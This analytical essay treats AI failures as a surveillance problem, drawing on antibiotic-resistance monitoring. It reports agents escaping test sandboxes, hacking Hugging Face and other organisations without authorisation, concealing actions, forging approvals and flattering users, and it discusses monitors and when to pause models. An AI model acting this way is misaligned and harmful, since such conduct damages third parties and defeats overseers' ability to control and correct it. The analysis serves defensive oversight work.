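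Faked screenshots are a weaker explanation, since it would take about 250 extra fakes in a month to account for the rise. Honest users who mistook a bug for a lie could more easily have contributed. Counting only public share links, which nobody can doctor, would exclude faked screenshots, but it would also leave out the incidents that matter most, because share links come from chatbots and evidence about agents mostly comes as screenshots.

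All the posts come from one platform. According to Eastern Eye, most of the people who reported incidents in 2026 were software developers using AI at work, so the count may reflect changes in how programmers work and reveal little about other users. The count also omits developers whose employers forbid them to share transcripts. The Observatory believes it undercounts incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two baselines to test whether more discussion explained the increase in incidents. The number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose about 1.3-fold. Incidents grew much faster than either count, and the share of screened posts that scored at least 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

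They also fitted a regression to the daily counts. The time trend alone implied growth of about 47% a month. After they adjusted for both baselines, the coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, or about 27% a month. By this measure, increased discussion accounts for over a third of the growth rate, and the rest is too large to be due to chance.

The baselines are good evidence that the rise wasn't simply due to people complaining more about AI, but they don't measure how many tasks agents performed. If developers moved from chatbots to agents while posting about AI only slightly more often, the share of posts with a credible incident would rise as it did. The baselines also don't rule out better screenshots as a cause, because clearer evidence can raise a post's score from 4 to 5 without adding to the number of screened posts. A change of scorer can't have caused the rise, since Claude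 Opus 4.6 scored all the posts.

The count depends on the number of agent tasks, the rate of incidents per task, and the share of incidents that users notice and post with good evidence. The table shows that very different changes in behaviour could produce the same 4.9-fold rise. The growth figures in the first two columns are invented.

| Growth in agent tasks | Growth in the share of incidents posted | Implied change in incidents per task |
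|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as many |
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.6 times as many |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | No real change |
| 5-fold | 2-fold | Half as many |

Agent use grew so much that the first row is implausible, but the study gives no reason to prefer any one of the other rows. It lists wider use and changes in reporting as possible causes. The data support the claim that X users reported many more credible incidents, but not that a given task had become riskier. The increase in reports is still useful for deciding how many staff should investigate them.

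### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating these factors. It starts with their four-part monitoring question, which specifies the subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT).

An analyst then estimates the harm (the number of risk events) and the exposure (the number of opportunities for one) in two successive periods. Dividing the first by the second gives the harm per exposure. The directions of the two trends determine the label:

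| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The analyst should use a direct, authoritative count if there is one, a combination of partial sources if there isn't, and experts' estimates as a last resort. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. Incident databases give only a minimum estimate of the harm.

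Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. They ask in how many conversations a year a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, among conversations in which American users seek support about either. Nobody has published that number, so they built it up:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% were American. Using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots, they estimated 34 million American weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
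2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also compared how often its models gave undesirable answers in such conversations. From this they estimated a rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

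| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harm: conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harmful conversations increased by 1.6 million from the year before, but each relevant conversation was less likely to be harmful. The label for this is "mitigating", which can mislead readers who don't also see the increase.

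The three steps make the last row look better supported than it is. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of undesirable answers, so the 0.15% cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. The number of users affects the result only by giving more weight to the later months. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's assessment of its own models and the assumption that other companies' chatbots were equally unsafe and improved at the same time.

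That assumption became riskier over the two years as ChatGPT's share of the market shrank. It is especially doubtful for companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. OpenAI's rates also come from what it calls challenging conversations, so 4 million is too high if ordinary ones are easier to handle.

The absolute numbers depend heavily on the 0.15% figure, which dates from October 2025, though the estimate applies it to both years. The figure also counts users per week rather than conversations, so someone who has three such conversations in a week counts once, and a conversation that continues into a second week counts twice.

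The yearly totals don't show a sharp fall in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, American users had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024. The figure was roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, just before the newer models arrived, based on an interpolated number of users. By December it had fallen to about 29,000, even though there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. An analyst who compared only the two years would conclude that the total was still rising. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period, so a surveillance team that has monthly data should use that data.

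To allow for error, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then ran simulations. These gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The simulations draw errors in harm and exposure independently, but here one estimate was calculated from the other, so an error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out. Most of the uncertainty is about whether OpenAI's rates of undesirable answers are right and apply to other companies, which the simulations don't represent separately.

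The method works better with a direct count. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and these reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The method assigned "mitigating" a weight of 91%. They still had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's reports and posts by Waymo, the largest operator.

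They could not reach a classification for cyberattacks and scams that use AI, because attackers don't announce how often they try and fail. Misalignment should be easier in this respect, because the developer's servers usually have a record of the tasks an agent completes without incident.

The paper acknowledges that its method won't identify new kinds of harm, because the analyst has to name the risk event first. The Observatory is more useful for finding them. It uses Claude to rate how new each behaviour would be to safety researchers, so staff can look for oddities that no definition covers. Once they find one, such as forged approvals, an analyst can write a monitoring question about it and try to measure how often it occurs.

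### The exposure figure that the Observatory needs

The Observatory could track the number of tasks each month in which a coding agent that can change files or accounts breaks an explicit instruction or conceals what it did. The exposure would be the number of all tasks in which an agent has that access, counted separately for each model version. The number of users would be a poor substitute, because one programmer may give an agent two tasks a day while another runs fifty at once. Tasks also vary in length, so the number of actions would be a useful second measure of exposure.

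OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could count the tasks that run on their own servers, but nobody has a full count of the tasks run on open-weight models. Companies that make coding tools may know more about the permissions the user gave and the instructions in force.

Even an exact number of tasks wouldn't show how readily users post incidents, but a developer could estimate this using its own random checks. Suppose the checks imply 20,000 incidents in a month, and the Observatory has 60 involving that developer's models. About one incident in 330 is then reaching the public count. If the next month's figures are 20,000 and 120, the public count has doubled because users have become more willing to post, not because the agents have got worse. If the developer published this ratio every few months, outsiders could use it to correct the public count in between.

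The developers also seem to have far more cases than the Observatory, whose total was 1,664 in early August. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Axios described these as security incidents, and the two figures cover different kinds of event, so dividing one by the other would not give a reporting rate.

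The Observatory has asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026). That would improve the count of incidents but would not show how many tasks the AI systems performed. Companies could reasonably object that task numbers are commercially sensitive, but they could publish them as an index with the first month set at 100. This would conceal the size of their business but still show whether incidents were growing faster than use.

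## How long detection takes and when to act

A developer with good data on its failures can still respond too late. To find the delays, it can record six dates for each failure: when the failure first occurred, when a log first captured it, when someone recognised it as a problem, when reviewers confirmed it, when they reported it to people who could act, and when a response took effect. Different people control the delays between these dates.

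| Delay | Who mostly controls it | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to first record | The developer or deployer, who decides what to log | Logging internal tests as well as public use |
| Record to recognition | Reviewers and the people who build monitors | More reviews, better-chosen samples, no backlog |
| Recognition to confirmation | Whoever holds the full transcript and the exact model version | Stored model versions and reviewers on call |
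| Confirmation to report | Managers and lawyers, within any legal deadline | A known route to the people who can stop the model |
| Report to response | Whoever has authority over the model | An older version that is ready to run |

The detection delay is the sum of the first two rows. The later steps can happen in a different order, because a developer may restrict a model on suspicion and confirm the failure afterwards.

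Resistance surveillance data are often reported slowly. Robillard, Sundermann and colleagues (2024) write in *Navigating the network* that American resistance data often flow one way, from clinical laboratories to public agencies. The drug company Pfizer aims to publish its surveillance data every six to eight months, and WHO publishes once a year. That may be often enough for treatment guidelines, but an AI developer might replace a model before the first figures came out. Urgent findings need a faster route, like the 24-hour alerts in the gonorrhoea project.

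### A resistance gene that spread unnoticed

Colistin is an antibiotic that doctors largely abandoned in the 1970s because it damages the kidneys. They later brought it back as a last resort against bacteria that resist almost all other antibiotics. By then, farmers in Europe and Asia had been giving it to pigs and poultry for decades.

In November 2015, researchers in China described *mcr-1*, a gene that protects bacteria from the antibiotic colistin. It sits on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that one bacterium can pass to another, even of a different species. The gene was already common when they described it. *Illustrative examples of probable transfer of resistance determinants from food animals* (Webb, Angulo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the researchers found it in 20.6% of 804 *E. coli* isolates from pigs at slaughter and 1.4% of 902 from patients.

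Once the gene's sequence was public, laboratories around the world searched for it in stored bacteria and genome databases. They found it in a sample from a child in Vietnam in 2008 and one from a calf in France in 2005. A Chinese collection contained three isolates with the gene, taken from chickens in the 1980s.

*The global distribution and spread of the mobilized colistin resistance gene mcr-1* (Wang, van Dorp and colleagues, 2018) estimates when the gene began to spread by comparing the DNA around it in 457 isolates from 31 countries. Small changes build up in DNA at a fairly steady rate, so the number of differences between two copies indicates how long ago they had a common ancestor. This stretch of DNA changes only about once every four years. The team concluded that all the copies descend from a single event in which the gene became able to move between plasmids, in about 2006 (likely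 range 2002 to 2008).

The chicken isolates from the 1980s don't fit this history well. The study that reported them found no more positive samples until 2004, and Wang and colleagues' results rule out the 1980s as the start of the present spread. The gene may have appeared then without becoming established, or something may be wrong with the old samples. The gene went unrecognised for about 30 years after the earliest reported isolate, or about nine years after the present spread began.

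By either measure, most of the delay came after the first record. The French calf's bacteria had been in a collection for ten years before anyone knew what they carried.

Webb and colleagues give several reasons why so few people were looking for colistin resistance. Specialists thought it was extremely rare and came only from mutations in a bacterium's chromosome, which its descendants inherit but its neighbours can't easily acquire. Colistin is also hard to test because its large molecules spread poorly through the growth medium, which makes the disc method unreliable, and stick to the plastic in laboratory equipment. Laboratories hadn't agreed on a method or how to interpret the results, and the EU made monitoring in *Salmonella* and *E. coli* compulsory only in 2014. Because laboratories tested so little, resistance continued to look rare, which gave them little reason to test more.

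China banned colistin as a growth promoter from November 2016, a year after the resistance gene was discovered. By then the gene was on several continents. Joy, Mouree and colleagues (2026) report in *mcr‐Mediated Colistin Resistance in Escherichia coli* that researchers had found it in more than 50 countries within four years of its discovery, though part of that rise must be due to the sudden interest in looking for it. They also report that genes of this family persist despite restrictions on colistin.

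A search for one exact gene sequence can miss a different gene with the same effect. In July 2016, researchers in Belgium described one such gene, *mcr-2*, which seemed to be more common than *mcr-1* among colistin-resistant *E. coli* from pigs there. An AI developer searching old transcripts should likewise look for the behaviour, such as a false report about a deletion, as well as the phrases used in the first known case.

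### Which logs to keep

Researchers used stored samples to date the spread of *mcr-1*, but they had few old ones. About 80% of the isolates with known dates in Wang and colleagues' collection came from 2012 to 2016. AI developers can store far more records. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic was able to review its records of 141,006 past test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

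Test logs contain few private conversations, so a developer can keep them for years with little risk to privacy. But the longer a company keeps customers' conversations, the more a thief could steal, a court could demand or a curious employee could read.

One compromise is to keep all conversations for a month and a small random sample, without identifying details, for a year. With 10 million conversations a day, a 0.3% sample would contain about 11 million after a year. If a newly discovered failure had affected one conversation in 100,000, the sample would hold about 110 cases, or two a week, enough to show roughly when the failure began. For a failure that affects one conversation in 10 million, the sample would probably contain only one case, so the developer would lose most of the history of very rare failures.

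The developer could also require staff to have a written case definition before they search the archive, and to record every search. Staff won't be able to contact the affected users, but the main purpose of a search a year later is to find out when the failure happened.

### Three AI timelines

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to compare three failures. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. In 2026, agents from both companies got out of test environments, so those two failures arose in testing rather than in customers' use.

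| | GPT-4o flattery | OpenAI's test escape | Anthropic's test escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 24 April 2025 | 12 May 2026 (early signs); 11 July (breach of Hugging Face) | April 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Some expert testers, before release | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the breach | Anthropic, while searching old logs |
| When the developer recognised the problem | 27 April | 19–20 July | 21–30 July |
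| Delay until then | 3 days | 10 weeks from the early signs; 9 days from the breach | 3 to 4 months |
| First response | 27 April | 19 July | No date found |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the GPT-4o update. The company began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. That night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

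This was a quick response to an easy case. Users could see the flattery in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI ran every copy of the model and could return to an older version. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version in those five days.

OpenAI could also have caught the problem before release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no pre-release test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version, so it released the model. A trial that measures how much people like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery.

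The second timeline is much longer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the test didn't need to stop.

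On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the problems it knew about and resumed testing. The people leading the response didn't understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The breach of Hugging Face began six days later.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies' teams connected. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began its own investigation after another alert on 19 July and linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

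OpenAI's monitors weren't running on these tests, but the company estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because by August OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitor's detection of this behaviour. Earlier alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and the 27 June alert had come two weeks before the breach.

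Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) dates the earliest to April and places Anthropic's disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. The State of AI, a news site, reports that two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The logs had recorded everything, but nobody had looked for this kind of failure until a competitor described a similar one.

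In a related case in August, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, so they hadn't escaped. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general network monitoring raised the alarm, and that a person maintaining an open-source project rejected malicious code from one of the agents. The institute had no purpose-built, real-time monitoring of the test. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the year's incidents. A lack of monitoring explains Anthropic's delay well but OpenAI's only in part, because OpenAI's staff received a warning and let the test continue.

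### The cost of another day

A developer that detects a failure at about its 1,000th case still has to confirm it and respond. The next table continues the earlier example, in which a failure starts at ten new cases a day, and shows the total number of cases by the time the response takes effect.

| Time from detection to response | No growth | Growth rate of 0.1 a day (doubles in 7 days) | Growth rate of 0.5 a day (doubles in 33 hours) |
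|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 day | 1,010 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
| 7 days | 1,070 | 2,100 | 34,000 |
| 14 days | 1,140 | 4,400 | 1.1 million |

The last figure is probably too high, because by then the failure would affect more than 5% of the 10 million daily conversations in the example, and its growth would probably have slowed.

When failures spread fast, responding sooner helps more than adding reviews. Doubling the number of reviews would halve the number of cases before detection. That would bring detection forward by 50 days with no growth, six days at a growth rate of 0.1, and only about 32 hours at 0.5. A company that takes a week to respond could save more than 32 hours by giving someone the authority to act at the weekend.

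If a faulty update affects 1% of 10 million daily conversations, each day of delay adds 100,000 cases, even if that share never grows. A single group of agents can also take thousands of actions within days. The Institute for Security and Technology cites Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

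Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger a response can prevent a slow argument. For example, the advice for gonorrhoea is to change treatment once resistance to a drug passes 5%. Officials then don't have to decide each time how much resistance is too much, and doctors know what to expect.

One objection to the 5% threshold is that it is the same whether doctors have a good alternative or are down to their last drug, although the case for switching early is much stronger when they have an alternative. Another is that it allows a lot of treatment failure. If the United States had as many cases as in 2017, 5% resistance would mean nearly 28,000 infections a year that the drug might not cure.

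A region can also pass the threshold well before the national average does, as the higher ciprofloxacin resistance in the American West suggests. But local figures are less certain. If a clinic finds 15 resistant isolates among 300, or 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

Resistance can also keep rising while officials collect data and rewrite their advice. A threshold should therefore be lower than the highest rate that people are willing to accept. If that highest rate is *L*, the failure rate grows at *r* a day, and a response takes *d* days, the trigger should be

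T = L e^(−rd)

Suppose an AI developer will accept a failure in at most one conversation in 10,000 and needs two days to respond. If the failure rate grows exponentially at 0.5 a day, the developer should act when it reaches about one conversation in 27,000. The developer won't know how fast a new failure is growing, so it will have to assume fast growth.

Thresholds based on rates work only for failures common enough to measure without an enormous number of reviews. For a rare failure that could do serious harm, such as an agent disabling its own monitor, a single well-documented case should trigger a response.

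### From watching to warning others

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, offer a set of warning levels for AI. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, and then look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

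The levels start at 0, where nobody has observed any of these. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, Level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 a consistent pattern across several deployments. At Level 4, incidents are widespread and have done measurable harm. At Level 5, people can no longer correct the system and harm is occurring on a large scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used, so a developer should plan to act well before then.

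They leave practical measures to later publications. The following ladder is one way to assign actions to the lower levels, based on whether a case is suspected, probable or confirmed.

| Step | Trigger | Nearest warning level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One credible suspected case | 1 | Save the logs and model version, search old records, review more conversations of that kind |
| Restrict | One probable case that could do serious harm, or several suspected cases in one deployment | 2 | Remove the permission involved, or pause that test or deployment |
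| Roll back | A confirmed serious failure, the same failure in several deployments, or a rate above the agreed threshold | 3 | Return all users to an older version |
| Warn others | Evidence that outsiders are affected, or that other companies' models may share the failure | Any | Tell those affected first, then other developers and the authorities |

A developer shouldn't wait until it has tried everything else before warning others. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its logs and find incidents from April. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were reaching the internet during tests, Anthropic might have found its own earliest cases about eight weeks sooner.

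The warning levels would need sharper definitions before a developer could use them as automatic triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents Level 2. They all arose during tests, which suggests Level 1, but they affected real organisations. The institute also identified two indicators in OpenAI's case and three in the most serious British case. Two indicators in the same system is one of the conditions for Level 3, and three in a single case is one of the conditions for Level 4. The levels seem better suited to describing the general state of AI risk than to deciding whether to stop a particular model immediately.

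### False alarms and late action

Suppose that pausing a model costs *C*, and that if an alarm is real, the pause prevents harm worth *H*. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real, *p*, satisfies

p > C / H

Stopping an internal test and rolling back a public model require different standards of proof. If stopping the test would cost $5,000 in lost work and prevent $5 million of harm, a 0.1% chance that the alarm is real would justify it. If rolling back the model would cost $2 million and prevent $10 million of harm, the chance would have to be 20%. These amounts are invented. In the earlier example of a monitor for hidden disobedience, 0.9% of all flags were real, compared with 45% of flags confirmed by an independent second check. A single flag would therefore be enough to pause the test, but the developer should wait for the second check to confirm it before rolling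 back the public model.

By this reasoning, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue was probably a mistake, even given what staff knew at the time. The test served no customers and was meant to measure how well the models could attack computer systems. OpenAI hasn't published how many equally worrying alerts had turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how often a stricter rule would have stopped work unnecessarily.

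OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue makes sense for internal tests. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could still take about 80 actions in those 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

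The rule wouldn't work for every alert. OpenAI's internal coding agents produced about 200 moderate alerts a month. If each one stopped all of those agents for four hours, the pauses would add up to 800 hours, which is longer than a month. Staff would soon find ways around the rule or start dismissing alerts without reading them. Pausing only the affected agent would make false alarms much less disruptive and so allow a lower threshold.

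Late action can also lead to much longer pauses. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI halted part of the training of its upcoming models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company describes the cost and delay to its research as significant. Stopping one evaluation in June would have been far less expensive and disruptive, even if the alarm had proved false.

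A developer can improve its thresholds by recording how each alarm turned out, including those that staff dismissed. It should recheck a random sample of the dismissed alarms a few weeks later, since a false alarm and a missed case can look the same at first. Regular drills would measure how long a rollback takes, which gives a value for *d* in the threshold formula. The drills should include nights and weekends, because the GPT-4o problem became clear on a Sunday and OpenAI's alert of 19 July also came on a Sunday.
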